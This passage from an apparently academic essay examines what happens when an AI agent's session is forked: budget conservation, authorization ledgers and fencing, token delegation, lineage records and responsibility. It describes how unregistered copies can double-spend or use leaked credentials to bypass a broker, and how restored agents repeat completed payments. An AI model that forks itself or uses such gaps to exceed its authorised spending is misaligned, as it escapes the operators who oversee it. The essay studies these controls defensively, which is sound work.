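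The first four come closest to Babcock's multiplying model, in which one individual is in two places. They don't help much with the invoice agent because they include too much. If the agent is its weights, it is also every other customer's agent running on the same model, and nobody would let all of those agents spend the invoice agent's budget. Character has a similar problem. Loi argues that another model, or even a human parodist, could reproduce Claude's recognisable manner, and that one continuing conversation could lose it.

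On the instance view, the branch with the new session ID would be the original after Claude Code's `/branch` command, because the running process continues there.

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, argues that we don't have to choose one meaning of "I" for a language model, because it can sensibly refer to the underlying model at some times and a single conversation at others. If a user complains about something a chatbot said in another window, the chatbot can reasonably deny saying it. The invoice agent's branches could also use "I" in both ways. Both could answer "I did" when asked who checked the invoices at step 140. If S1 then paid a supplier at step 151, S2 could truthfully say "I didn't pay it". That is clear enough for conversation, but an auditor would need to know which branch was speaking.

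### How much the answers depend on the question

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave agents invented identities. At the start of every session, the harness loaded a file containing the agent's name, its mission and the identity it descended from. They tested 16 identities with three configurations of OpenAI models, for a total of 48 agents. When asked directly for their immediate predecessor, all 48 named it. When asked to describe themselves in four sentences, including where they came from, only one named it. Only 14 gave their own name, while 39 gave the label of the software package they ran on.

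When a supervisor asks a forked agent to describe itself, the agent may not mention the fork, although it could name its source if asked. In a follow-up with eight identities, no descriptions contained three key identifiers at first, but seven did when the prompts named the required details. Even a complete answer doesn't prove which branch gave it, because a copy with the same file would give the same answer.

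The answers may still help to predict what a branch will do. A branch might hand over work more readily to a copy it regards as itself than to one it regards as a stranger. Information about the other party can also affect a model's behavior. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Language-model agents typically betray each other in these games, but signals that the other agent is similar can lead them to cooperate.

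Cooperation of that kind works because both players should make the same choice, but the invoice agent's branches need to make different choices, since exactly one should pay each supplier. If both reason identically, they will both pay or both wait. If they instead choose at random, each paying with probability *q* independently of the other, the probability that exactly one pays is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than one half, even if both want to cooperate. An outside instruction, such as "S1 pays", would let them choose differently every time, whether or not S1 is the original.

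## Protocols for dividing credentials, budgets and tasks between copies

If a fork copies the invoice agent's limit of 100 units along with its conversation, the two branches can spend 200 between them, as the two machines restored from one snapshot could. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts from nearly the same case. An agent may submit payments, spend at most 100 units and occupy one production slot. It then produces two successors. If a rule checks each successor separately, both pass and receive the agent's permissions, so together they can spend 200 units and occupy two slots.

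Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of language-model agents running over budget, drawn from 21 software projects. A wider catalogue that includes feature requests and known gaps has 110 entries. Of these, 27 involve retry loops, the most common cause, and 11 involve an agent that hands work to several others at once. Khan looked for projects with such complaints, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

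Khan also ran an experiment in which several agents spent from one budget without coordinating, and they exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. With three more careful methods, including an ordinary counter that only one agent can update at a time, they never exceeded it in 30 runs. Khan's own method uses the programming language Rust to make the budget a value that a program can't duplicate. If a program hands the budget to a helper and then tries to spend it as well, the program won't compile. This catches mistakes in the program but not a fork made from outside it, because when an operator clones a whole running environment, the clone's memory includes the budget.

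### What the copies may receive

A safe rule has to consider all the copies together. Suppose an agent received *B* units and has spent *s* of them. If a fork gives its children *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, the rule is:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *B* − *s*

In words, the children's shares must not add up to more than the parent has left. This is the conservation condition.

The invoice agent has paid nothing by step 150, so the operator can divide 100 units. Shares of 60 and 40 meet the condition, as do shares of 50 and 30, which leave 20 unassigned, but shares of 100 and 100 do not. If the agent had already paid out 25 units, shares of 50 and 50 would exceed the remaining 75.

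The condition also applies at every later fork. Suppose S1 gets 60 units and S2 gets 40. S1 pays a supplier 20, which leaves it 40. It then forks into two branches with 25 and 15. The 20 already spent, the 25 and 15 in the new branches, and the 40 in S2 still add up to 100.

The rule is harder to apply to payments whose outcome is unknown. In a companion paper, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a coordinator that may make two paid requests and gives one each to workers A and B. B uses its request. A sends a payment, but the reply gets lost. After a while the coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back A's request and lets B use it. Then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments when only two were allowed, although each allocation looked correct when the coordinator made it.

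One remedy is to set aside the most a payment could cost before sending it, and to keep that amount reserved until there is proof of what happened. A long wait doesn't count as proof. At every moment, the units available, in transit, reserved, in doubt, spent and written off must add up to the units issued. If the invoice agent had a 30-unit payment in doubt at step 150, the operator could divide only 70 units between the branches.

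Conserving the budget limits total spending but doesn't stop the branches from duplicating work. If S1 has 60 units and S2 has 40, each could pay the same 35-unit invoice. The supplier would then be paid twice, although the total of 70 is within the budget. The operator therefore has to divide the invoices as well as the money, for example by giving each branch different suppliers to pay.

### Permissions that cannot be split

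The same condition applies to the manager's single-use approval, but the approval can't be split, so at most one branch can hold it. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) has a similar rule for tool actions in general. After a fork or a restore, the same action may appear at several places in a workflow, but the system must authorise it at most once.

The approval also affects how the operator should divide the money. Suppose the large payment is for 55 units. If each branch gets 50, neither can make the payment, even with the approval. Shares of 60 and 40 work if the branch with 60 also gets the approval.

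If the operator assigns an approval to one branch, the fork is uneven in at least that respect. The operator could instead keep the approval in an outside record and let the first branch that requests it use it. The two branches would then have equal access, but only while both could reach the record.

Zhu and Wang's budget paper proves a general limit of this kind. Suppose two branches, S1 and S2, share a single-use approval, and S1 loses its connection to both S2 and the outside record. S1 then can't tell whether S2 has already used the approval. Going ahead risks using it twice, and waiting risks leaving a valid approval unused. A branch that must be able to act while cut off from the others therefore needs its own exclusive share in advance.

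### Fencing the parent and activating the children

Zhu and Wang designed their authorization protocol for agents that change their own code, but its rules could also govern copies that an operator makes. The protocol's main operation is fencing, which stops an agent from using its old permissions from a definite moment on. This has to happen outside the agent, because the agent's own record will still list those permissions.

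The protocol uses a ledger and a broker, neither of which the agent can alter. The ledger records who holds which permissions and how much each holder has spent. Protected actions such as payments can only go through the broker, which checks the ledger before allowing them. Zhu and Wang call each holder of permissions a generation. Every generation has a new sequence number, a list of its ancestors and, unless it is the first, exactly one parent. Two branches of one session, for example, would be different generations even if they ran identical software.

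In a replacement, one generation takes over from another:

1. The ledger records the new generation as a proposal with no permissions.
2. Someone independent of whoever proposed the new generation approves it.
3. The ledger reserves some or all of the old generation's remaining permissions for it. Until this is settled, the old generation can't start any new protected action.
4. In a single step, the ledger fences the old generation and activates the new one.

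A partitioning fork replaces one generation with two or more and skips the reservation. The ledger receives descriptions of all the children at once. It checks that each child has the same parent and an independent approval, that their budgets meet the conservation condition, and that no single-holder permission goes to two of them. Then it fences the parent and activates all the children in one step, so a machine crash leaves the parent active if it happens before that step and the children active if it happens afterwards.

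Suppose the invoice agent is labeled generation 1 before the fork. The operator could replace it with generation 2, which gets 60 units and the approval, and generation 3, which gets 40 units. The process that was running S1 could continue as generation 2, but in the ledger generation 1 has ended and has two successors, as in Babcock's death model. Generation 1 ended because the operator chose a procedure that ends it, not because it broke apart.

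Zhu and Wang's prototype doesn't let two active generations hold the same permitted action, although the general version of the protocol allows several holders if the original grant provided for them. If "pay a supplier" is a single action in the prototype's ledger, only one branch can pay anyone, and the other can't use its units for payments. For both branches to pay suppliers, the operator would have to register narrower actions, such as one for each half of the supplier list. This is extra work, but it would also stop both branches from paying the same supplier.

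Permissions also have to describe whole actions. Suppose one branch may read confidential data and the other may send files outside the company. Each permission may be harmless alone, but together the branches could send out confidential data, which nobody authorised. Zhu and Wang therefore have the broker check the complete action, including the data's origin, destination and purpose. A single current grant has to cover all of it, so the branches can't combine their permissions to get around the limits.

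### Revocation and rollback

Revoking generation 1 also cancels the permissions of generations 2 and 3, whereas fencing it during the fork leaves them unchanged. When generation 1 is revoked, the ledger adds it to a permanent list of cancelled ancestors, and the broker then refuses new actions by any generation descended from it. Nobody has to find the descendants first, because the broker refuses even one that was offline the next time it tries to pay. This depends on a complete record of ancestry, and it doesn't reverse payments that have already gone through.

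If the manager discovers that the agent misread an account number at step 140, revoking generation 1 stops both branches, even if one has since corrected the number. If the mistake instead happened in generation 3, after the fork, the manager can revoke that generation alone and leave generation 2 working. To restart work after revoking generation 1, someone outside the agent has to issue a new grant, which the ledger accepts only when no generation is active in the group it governs.

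A rollback restores an earlier version of the agent's software but not its earlier permissions. The restored version becomes a new generation whose parent is the generation it replaces, and it can receive at most what that parent has left. If generation 2 has spent 20 of its 60 units, its successor gets no more than 40, even if a budget of 100 appears in its restored conversation.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents restored from a checkpoint repeated a completed action in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 0 of 10 without a restore. If the action is a payment, a ledger that still records it after the restore can limit the damage, because the repeated payment has to come out of the remaining budget.

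### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang prove six results about their protocol. The most important here is that the amount already spent under a grant, plus whatever its active generations have left, never exceeds the grant. They also prove that a fork can't increase this total, that no descendant can start a new protected action after a revocation, that parent and child never hold the same transferred permissions at once, that rollback doesn't revive old permissions, and that an agent can't approve its own successor.

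The proofs rest on ten assumptions. The most demanding is that every protected action goes through the broker. If the invoice agent's conversation contains the bank password, a branch can pay without the broker, and the ledger can't prevent it. The proofs also assume that nobody can forge a generation's identity, that the ledger records every generation's parent, that each change to the ledger happens completely or not at all, and that the approvers are independent.

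An operator could break these assumptions by accident by forking the session with an ordinary command and never registering the fork. Both branches would then identify themselves to the broker as generation 1. They still couldn't spend 200 units between them, because the ledger would deduct every payment from the same 100. But they could pay one supplier twice, and the ledger would attribute both payments to generation 1.

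The protocol would also help with the two restored machines that used the same reference number for the payments to suppliers A and B. Zhu and Wang's broker treats a request as a repeat only if the reference and all the details match. It rejects a request with the same reference but different details, so the agent finds out that supplier B has not received the money.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 scripted cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. It gave the right answer in every case through each of two interfaces, for 64 runs. A separately written checker accepted all 64 logs and rejected 28 versions the researchers had falsified. They also compared the prototype with four simpler rules they had written themselves.

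| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Allow actions while the session is live | 14 |
| Refuse any agent whose software has changed | 18 |
| Check each new generation against its parent's limits separately | 29 |
| Cancel permissions along the chain of delegation | 23 |
| The full protocol | 32 |

The rule that checks each generation separately lets two branches spend 200 units, yet it got 29 of the 32 cases right. This unsafe rule scored well because 24 of the cases concern changes to the agent's software, and only one is a plain case of two siblings copying a budget. The score is also weak evidence of how often the rule would fail in use, since the researchers chose the cases to cover different kinds of failure.

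In one further test of budgets, an agent had spent 25 of its 100 units before it forked, and its children held the remaining 75 between them. In another, an agent had spent 90 units, and its successor could spend only the last 10. The researchers also killed the program at 16 points during a replacement. It recovered to the state before the handover 12 times and to the state after it 4 times. It never recovered to a state in which both generations were active or neither was.

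The prototype has had only limited testing with real agent software. Zhu and Wang used two public systems: the Enoch agent, on which Zhao and Zhao also rely, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. In each, one real descendant replaced its predecessor, and the broker then refused the predecessor. Forks occurred only in the scripted cases.

The prototype also lacks features a company would need. It doesn't check who is sending a request, although the proofs assume this check. Its budgets count only actions and tokens, and the crash tests cover a ledger in a single file, not one spread over several machines. It also can't merge two branches into one generation that holds what both had left.

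### Designs in which the source keeps its authority

Zhu and Wang's authorization protocol always ends the parent when it forks, but conservation doesn't require this. In their budget paper, the parent survives. When it delegates work, the ledger moves units from the parent's balance to the child in one step. S1 could give 40 units to S2 and keep 60, the same division as in the fork above. The numbers are the same whether S1 is a surviving parent or one of two new generations, so the conservation condition doesn't determine whether a fork is budding or binary fission.

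L3M, a system from Amazon for running agents, treats a fork as budding. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes how to start a new agent from any point in another agent's log, for instance to follow up a side question. The new agent inherits the conversation up to that point, and its grant is "no wider than the source's".

A grant in L3M determines what an agent may do, such as which files it can change, which websites it can reach and whether it may start other agents. The rule that a fork's grant can be no wider than the source's applies to each fork separately, so it doesn't limit the combined total. This is fine for permission to read a folder, since reading doesn't use the permission up. But if we applied the same rule to a spending limit of 100 units, every fork could spend the full 100.

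L3M does have a conservation rule for helpers that an agent starts in the normal way. Each agent has an allowance of model calls, known as fuel, and lends part of it to each helper. The software refuses a loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel. When the helper retires, the loan goes back to the parent. Eisenach and colleagues prove that after one round of loans, the helpers' limits and the parent's remaining fuel add up to no more than the parent's limit. The proof does not yet cover a whole run with later loans and returns.

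They state no such limit for forks. If a fork's fuel came from the source's allowance or from its parent's, the lending rule would cover it. Even then, the rule would limit only the number of model calls, and an agent can spend a lot of money in one call.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a stricter kind of budding. A fork gets new process identities and drops any actions the model had requested but the system had not yet carried out. The system checks the copy's permissions against what the source holds now and removes any that have expired, have been revoked or allow only a limited number of uses. S2 would therefore start without the manager's approval, and nobody would have to decide which branch gets it. The system also reserves the copy's budget out of the current parent's, so forking adds no money.

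### Moving an agent to a single successor

Sometimes the operator wants one agent to continue somewhere else, for example on another server. Zhao and Zhao have a protocol for this with six phases:

1. The source stops taking on new work, and the system fences it.
2. The system saves a checkpoint of the agent's identity, memory, software version and unfinished work.
3. It checks that the saved state is intact and that the target can run it.
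4. It connects the target to the services and credentials available there.
5. It loads the agent's state without letting the agent start work.
6. After further checks, the target takes a new authority number, settles any action whose outcome is uncertain and resumes the same tasks.

Each handover increases the authority number, and participating services reject work that carries an old number. If the move fails before the target becomes active, the operator can reopen the source, but only after establishing that no target is running. Once the target is active, the source stays fenced even if it comes back online.

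When an agent moves to a new server, the copy there becomes the agent and the process on the old server loses its authority. This fits the persisting model, but the survivor is the copy on the new server, whereas in budding it would be the branch that stayed in place. Other copies of the checkpoint can still run as replicas or descendants, under whatever policy the operator declares. They have the same memories, but only the authorised successor may act as the agent's sole continuation.

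Zhao and Zhao tested the protocol in seven supervised round trips between two agent platforms, and none of the 14 fenced installations would run afterwards. But the protection works only if copies and services respect the authority number. If somebody has a separate copy with working credentials, the bank can't tell that the copy is out of date. Zhao and Zhao say that stopping such a copy would take fencing by the provider, cancellation of the credentials or an outside authority service. The bank's protection therefore depends on how well the agent's credentials identify who is using them.

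### Acting for someone or as someone

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account through a token. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can exchange one token for another and distinguishes two possible meanings of the new token.

In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the party the program works for (the subject) and the program (the actor). In impersonation, the program receives the subject's rights within some limits and is "indistinguishable from B in that context", where B is the subject. A bank that receives a delegation token for the invoice agent can see that S2 is paying on behalf of the company, but with an impersonation token it sees only the company.

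If both branches keep the token that S1 had before the fork, the result is much like impersonation, except that nobody approved it. The token names S1 as the actor, so the bank cannot tell that S2 is using it. To the bank, S1 seems to be in two places, as on the multiplying model.

Delegation tokens can represent either kind of fork. For binary fission, the operator cancels the old token and gives each branch a new one that names the company as the subject and that branch as the only actor. For budding, S1 keeps its token and S2 gets one that names S2 as the current actor and S1 as an earlier one. The standard supports such chains, with the most recent actor outermost. A token can also specify in advance who may become an actor, so an operator could let S2 obtain a delegated token while excluding unregistered copies.

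Under the standard, a service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the main contents of the token and the current actor. The chain lists earlier actors for information only. If someone revokes S1, a bank that follows the standard won't refuse S2 merely because S1 appears further down the chain. Revoking a whole line of descent therefore needs a separate check, like the one Zhu and Wang assign to their broker.

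Token exchange doesn't conserve a budget either. Unless the old token is single-use, it stays valid after the exchange. Extending one token doesn't extend the other, and cancelling one needn't cancel the other. If S1's token permits payments up to 100 units and S2 receives one with the same limit, the standard provides no way to add up what they spend. Delegation lets the bank see which branch made a payment, but keeping both branches together within 100 units still requires a shared ledger or separate limits that add up to 100.

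### What each design costs

| Design | What happens to the source | What limits the combined total |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioning fork (Zhu and Wang) | The ledger fences it | The children's shares fit what it had left |
| Delegated budget (Zhu and Wang) | It continues with a smaller balance | The child's share comes out of its balance |
| Fork in L3M | It continues | No limit stated for forks |
| Fork in *Agent libOS* | It continues | The copy's budget is reserved against the current parent's |
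| Migration (Zhao and Zhao) | The system fences it | Only one successor has authority |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Its token normally stays valid | Nothing in the standard |

A partitioning fork fences the parent, generation 1, so it can no longer pay anyone, but the company's tracker still lists the invoice job under S1. Someone has to assign the job to generation 2 or generation 3, or split it into two jobs. The tracker is separate from the ledger, so the two may briefly be out of sync, and a colleague could see the job assigned to an agent that can't do it. If only one generation can hold permission to close the job, two branches can't both report the batch as finished, but the operator must remember to give one of them that permission.

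Budding avoids the reassignment, because S1 keeps the job and S2 helps. If S1 crashes, though, S2 lacks S1's share of the money and perhaps the approval, even if it has nearly everything else it needs to finish. With Zhu and Wang's ledger, the operator can replace the crashed generation with a new one that receives whatever the crashed one had left. The operator can do this without the crashed generation's cooperation, because the ledger still lists it as active.

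The choice also matters if one branch turns out to be faulty. Suppose that after the fork one branch starts sending money to the wrong account, and the operator can't tell beforehand which one it will be. If the operator gives all 100 units to one branch, the company is equally likely to lose nothing or all 100, assuming the faulty branch spends its whole share. If each branch gets 50, the company loses 50 for certain. The average loss is 50 either way, but an even split avoids the risk of losing all 100. But it also leaves neither branch able to make the 55-unit payment.

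Giving authority to the wrong branch may also cause only a delay. This can happen when the product, by default, leaves the old session ID with the source. If the bank accepts payments only from S1 but the operator has moved on to S2, the branch doing the work can't pay. S1 could then pay the batch again if someone reopens it later, as could happen after `/branch`.

Correcting the choice is harder in some designs than in others. In L3M, the parent can retire a helper and get its fuel back. In Zhu and Wang's authorization protocol, revoking generation 3 doesn't return its unspent units to generation 2, and the two can't merge. If generation 2 needs that money, the operator has to stop it as well and obtain a new grant from outside. But returning money quickly is also risky. If generation 3 has sent a payment and the reply hasn't arrived, giving its units to generation 2 could repeat the case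 of the two workers, in which a late payment went through after someone else had spent the money.

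## Recording which copy came from which

Zhu and Wang's broker can refuse every descendant of a revoked agent only because the ledger lists each agent's parent. Anyone designing such a ledger has to decide whether the source agent survives a fork, because the family tree depends on the answer.

Suppose the operator of the invoice agent forks session S1 at steps 150, 200 and 250, which creates S2, S3 and S4, and all four sessions are still running. If forking is budding, S1 is a parent with three offspring:

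```
S1  from step 1
├── S2  branches off at step 150
├── S3  branches off at step 200
└── S4  branches off at step 250
```

If forking is binary fission, every fork ends one agent and begins two. The session ID S1 then passes from A to B, D and F:

```
A  steps 1–150 (session S1)
├── B  steps 151–200 (session S1)
│   ├── D  steps 201–250 (session S1)
│   │   ├── F  from step 251 (session S1)
│   │   └── G  from step 251 (session S4)
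│   └── E  from step 201 (session S3)
└── C  from step 151 (session S2)
```

### What each tree makes easy to find

An auditor may want to know who acted at step 120. On the budding tree it was S1, which the operator can still open, question and stop, while on the fission tree it was A, which no longer exists. The budding answer is more convenient, but it may suggest that the step affects only S1. All four sessions have that step in their records, which is obvious on the fission tree because all four descend from A.

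The fission tree also makes it easier to decide which copies to revoke. If S1 picked up a wrong account number at step 180, the operator can revoke B and everything below it. On the budding tree, the operator has to compare step numbers to avoid revoking S2, which branched off before the mistake.

| Step of S1's mistake | Sessions that carry it | What to revoke on the fission tree | What to revoke on the budding tree |
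|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | S1, S2, S3, S4 | A and its descendants | S1 and all its offspring |
| 180 | S1, S3, S4 | B and its descendants | S1 and the offspring that branched off after step 180 |
| 220 | S1, S4 | D and its descendants | S1 and the offspring that branched off after step 220 |
| 260 | S1 | F | S1 alone |

The trees also give different totals for how many agents have existed. By Babcock's formulas, three forks give four agents if the parent persists and seven if it doesn't. The same 28 payments would average seven per agent on the budding tree and four on the fission tree. Both trees show four agents running now, so an auditor can use either one to count the agents that can still spend money.

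A fork from an earlier point in a session's history is hard to record on the fission tree. Suppose S1 has reached step 260 and the operator forks it from step 100. On the budding tree, this adds one line, for an S5 that branches off at step 100. On the fission tree, A would have to end at step 100, though the record already shows it working until step 150. The operator would have to divide A into two agents, which would make any earlier report that mentions A ambiguous. It is also hard to believe that a fork made today ended an agent 160 steps ago.

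An operator needs the session IDs to convert the fission tree above into a budding tree. Without them, either product of each fork could be the continuing parent, so eight budding trees would fit. Converting the budding tree into a fission tree requires the step numbers, because S2, S3 and S4 could otherwise have branched off in any of six orders, each with its own fission tree. An operator can draw both trees from a record of each fork's source, its step and the branch that kept the old ID.

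### Logs that share event identifiers

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system for running agents that treats the log as the agent's primary state. Every model call, tool call, rule change and result is an event, and the software only ever adds events to the log. Each event has an identifier, a timestamp, the name of the actor that produced it and usually a pointer to the event that caused it. The software reconstructs the agent's current state by replaying the log from the beginning.

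A fork in ActiveGraph copies the parent's events, including their identifiers, up to a chosen cut-off and then adds its own. If the cut-off is event 150, the first 150 events in the two logs are the same. Nakajima argues that anyone can therefore verify descent by reading the two logs and seeing where they stop matching. A separate note such as "copied from S1" could be wrong or out of date.

With one event per step, the invoice agent's sessions would share these numbers of events:

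| | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S1** | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| **S2** | | 150 | 150 |
| **S3** | | | 200 |

An auditor who had only the four logs could rebuild the fission tree from these numbers. S1 and S4 share the most events, so they separated last. S3 separated from their common line at event 200, and S2 at event 150. But the auditor couldn't rebuild the budding tree, because the table stays the same if S1 and S4 swap names. The shared events show that the two sessions have a common past, but not which one continued the old session. ActiveGraph gives a fork its own numbering after the cut-off, which might reveal which log is the copy, but that numbering is a marker someone chose to add, like a session ID.

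Matching identifiers don't always prove descent either. The identifiers in Nakajima's sample log are serial numbers such as evt_007, which an unrelated run could also use, so the auditor should compare the contents of the events too. Even identical contents can come from separate runs. ActiveGraph comes with a demonstration that researches three invented companies, using stored answers instead of live model calls. Nakajima ran it more than once, and the runs produced identical logs of 671 events, though no run was a copy of another. This is much less likely with live model calls, whose answers vary.

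Shared identifiers help trace actions as well as copies. If the agent made a payment at step 120, all four logs would contain it under the same identifier, and an auditor who removed duplicates would count it once. ActiveGraph doesn't repeat the payment when it rebuilds a copy's state, because it reads the stored result from the log. The auditor can't use the actor field to identify the responsible branch, because that field records the user or software component that produced the event, and the copies inherit it unchanged.

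### Fields that point to the source

*Fork a session via agent.fork_session()* describes a command in Agno, a framework for building agents, that copies every run in a session into a new session. A run is one request to the agent and the work it does in response. The copied runs get new IDs, so an auditor can't match them to the originals by ID. If one run made a payment, the payment appears under a different run ID in each session, and an auditor who added up the runs would count it more than once.

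Two fields, both called `forked_from_session_id`, make up for this. The field on each copied run holds the ID of the session where the run took place, and later forks don't change it. The field on the session holds the ID of the session it was directly copied from, and Agno overwrites it in each new copy.

Agno's example is a session called root, which someone forks to make mid, which someone then forks to make leaf. Leaf's session field contains mid, and its runs' fields contain root. We can extend the example with a fourth session, tip, forked from leaf. Suppose that root has three runs and that mid and leaf each add one before the next fork. If the run field works as Agno defines it, the sessions contain:

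| Session | Its immediate source | Original session of each copied run |
|---|---|---|
| root | none | none |
| mid | root | runs 1–3: root |
| leaf | mid | runs 1–3: root; run 4: mid |
| tip | leaf | runs 1–3: root; run 4: mid; run 5: leaf |

The run fields quickly show who acted at step 120. Without opening the sessions in between, someone looking at tip can see that run 2 took place in root. To find the whole chain of forks, they would follow the session fields from tip to leaf, mid and root.

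Deleting a session breaks that chain. If mid had added no run of its own, its ID would appear nowhere in tip, so deleting leaf would remove the only record that tip descends from mid. An operator who revoked mid for a bad credential might then miss tip. This doesn't happen with only three sessions, because leaf's two fields identify mid and root.

The session field alone also can't show the order in which S2, S3 and S4 split from S1, because it would contain S1 in all three. The number of copied runs would show the order if S1 added at least one run between forks. Agno also has a `fork` command that starts a new run inside the same session, so some branches share a session ID and neither session field distinguishes them.

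Agno's record follows the budding model, in which the source keeps its ID and every copy points back to it. Agno's *Fork Session*, which covers the same command for teams of agents, calls the new session "unrelated to the source", but this seems to mean that the two can change independently afterwards. A reader who took the phrase literally might leave the copies out of an investigation, though the same page explains the fields that connect them to the source.

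According to OpenAI, a forked Codex thread has a field called `forkedFromId`, which identifies the source thread "when known". Like Agno's session field, it goes back only one step, so finding the first ancestor means opening each thread in turn. If the source was in the middle of a turn, the fork also gets the marker that Codex writes when a user interrupts a turn, so a reader of the copy can see that the last piece of work was unfinished at the fork. With the invoice agent, the marker could be a warning that S1 may still be sending a payment that S2 has no result for.

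Some Codex forks leave no file behind, because Codex keeps temporary threads only in memory. The `/side` command starts a temporary fork for a side question, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. If that fork changed something outside the conversation, an investigator might find the change but no saved thread to attribute it to.

### Two rules for choosing the original

Software designers usually decide which branch is the original by choosing which one keeps the ID. Two published proposals try to give a general rule, but they produce different trees.

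The "mitosis rule" ties an agent's identity to a cryptographic key, a secret number that its holder uses to sign messages so that others can check who sent them. The operator holds a master key for each agent. A copy that runs under the same master key counts as the same agent in another place. A copy with a new key counts as a child, and its signed birth record names its parent. If the master key and all its backups are lost, the agent counts as dead, and a successor built from its memory is also a child.

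The rule's name is misleading because the rule describes budding, whereas mitosis in biology gives two cells equivalent sets of chromosomes. If S1 keeps its master key and S2, S3 and S4 get new ones, the rule produces the budding tree. It can also produce the fission tree if the operator destroys S1's key at each fork and issues two new ones.

The rule lets a bank check a signature without trusting the operator's database, and it lets an agent keep its identity when it moves to another company's servers. It works best when each new copy gets its own key at the moment of the fork.

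An ordinary fork doesn't do this. If S1 and S2 both use the old key, the rule counts them as one agent, as on the multiplying model, and the bank can't tell which of them paid a supplier. The rule's proponent suggests giving each device its own key, signed with the master key. That would identify the branch that made each payment, but the rule would still treat the branches as one agent, so it wouldn't determine which of them may use the manager's approval.

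It is also odd for the loss of a key to end an agent, since its conversation, tools and task would be the same the day after the loss as the day before. Nozick's closest-continuer view faces a similar complaint. The complaint against the key rule matters less if the rule is meant to decide whose instructions a bank should accept, because a bank has good reason to refuse an agent that can no longer prove who it is. But then the rule is a policy for recognising agents, and someone could adopt it without believing that the agent had ended.

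ClawSouls, which develops a standard format for describing AI personas, takes almost the opposite position. Its paper *Agent Identity Fork* (2026), by Tom Lee, distinguishes three kinds of fork. A symmetric fork has no original and no copy. In an asymmetric fork, someone designates one instance as the primary. In a cascading fork, someone forks an instance that is itself a fork. ClawSouls considers symmetric forks the most common, and calls choosing a primary useful but philosophically arbitrary, because the label is "imposed externally".

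The main example is a persona that a user installs on a laptop, a phone and a home server. After a month of separate use, the three instances have different memories and habits. It is reasonable to say that none of them is the original, partly because the user installed the same description three times and no agent was running beforehand. The invoice agent, by contrast, had worked for 150 steps before its first fork, and S1 still existed afterwards. The persona example is closer to restoring one snapshot on three machines than to an ordinary session fork.

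Dismissing a label because it is external also creates a problem. Exact copies of a conversation differ only externally at the moment of the fork, so if external differences never counted, every exact fork would be symmetric, even one where only S1 could open the bank account. A label attached for convenience tells us little, but access to the account is just as external and affects what each branch can do.

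Lee's proposal is more useful on merging branches. Combining all their memories can leave the merged agent with contradictions, while keeping only the shared ones discards everything since the fork. ClawSouls concludes that a merged agent is a new one and that perfect merging is impossible once the branches have diverged in any important way. Whether or not that is right, a merged agent has two sources, so neither of the trees above can represent it. A single field for the source session, like those in Codex and Agno, would record only one of them.

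### The same dispute about species

Biologists have had a similar argument about species. The German entomologist Willi Hennig founded modern systematics, the study of how organisms are related and classified. He held that when a species' lineage splits, the species ends and two new ones begin. Under this rule, often called Hennig's convention, a species lasts from the split that produced it until the next split or its extinction. The rule corresponds to the fission tree.

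Critics answer that many splits are very uneven. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued that new species often arise from small populations at the edge of a species' range while the main population changes little, a process called budding speciation. *Clarkia lingulata*, a wildflower known from a couple of sites in one Californian river canyon, seems to have budded from the more widespread *Clarkia biloba*. By Hennig's convention, the original *C. biloba* ended at the split, and today's *C. biloba* is a new species. Many botanists would find it strange that a split in one canyon could make plants across the state a new species.

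Defenders can reply that the convention requires only the order of the splits. Nobody has to decide how small one population must be, or how little the larger one must change, for the larger one to count as the surviving ancestor. This helps in practice when evidence is limited, as it often is with fossils. The auditor with four ActiveGraph logs is in the same position and can work out the order of the forks but not which session continued.

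The choice affects what scientists count. If one species splits three times in the same pattern as the invoice agent's forks, Hennig's convention gives seven species, three of which have ended. The budding account gives four species, none of which has ended. Under both, each split adds one living species. A palaeontologist who counted the three endings as extinctions would overestimate how often species die out, because no population disappeared. An operator who reported three "terminated" agents from the fission tree would make the same mistake.

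Two biologists could agree on which populations separated, when they did so and how much each one changed, yet disagree about whether the ancestral species still exists. More fossils or DNA would not settle that disagreement, so it is at least partly about convention. Defenders of budding speciation also rely on facts, because evidence can show whether a split was lopsided or even. But using that difference to decide which population keeps the name is a convention.

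The same division applies to agents. It is a fact that S2 branched off at step 150 and that S1 kept the bank access, if it did. Calling S1 the original because of that access is a convention, though a sensible one for a company that needs to know which agent can pay. A botanist has to infer from living plants how unevenly *Clarkia* split, but an operator can record which branch kept the access when the fork happens.

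## Who is responsible for what the copies do

A record of forks can show which branch made a payment, but not who should answer for it. Answering for it may mean compensating whoever lost money, losing permissions, or finishing a job an earlier agent took on. People disagree about whether a language-model agent can also deserve blame, but the practical questions mostly don't depend on that.

### Three cases

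Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the invoice agent had already sent 30 units to a wrong account at step 140. If the fork at step 150 is budding, S1 made that payment and S2 did not yet exist. If it is binary fission, the agent that made the payment ended at the fork, so either no running agent is responsible for it or both branches are. Budding gives a clearer answer about who is responsible, but it is a poor guide to preventing another mistake. Both branches contain whatever in the record led to the first one, so an operator who corrects only S1 leaves S2 just as likely to repeat it.

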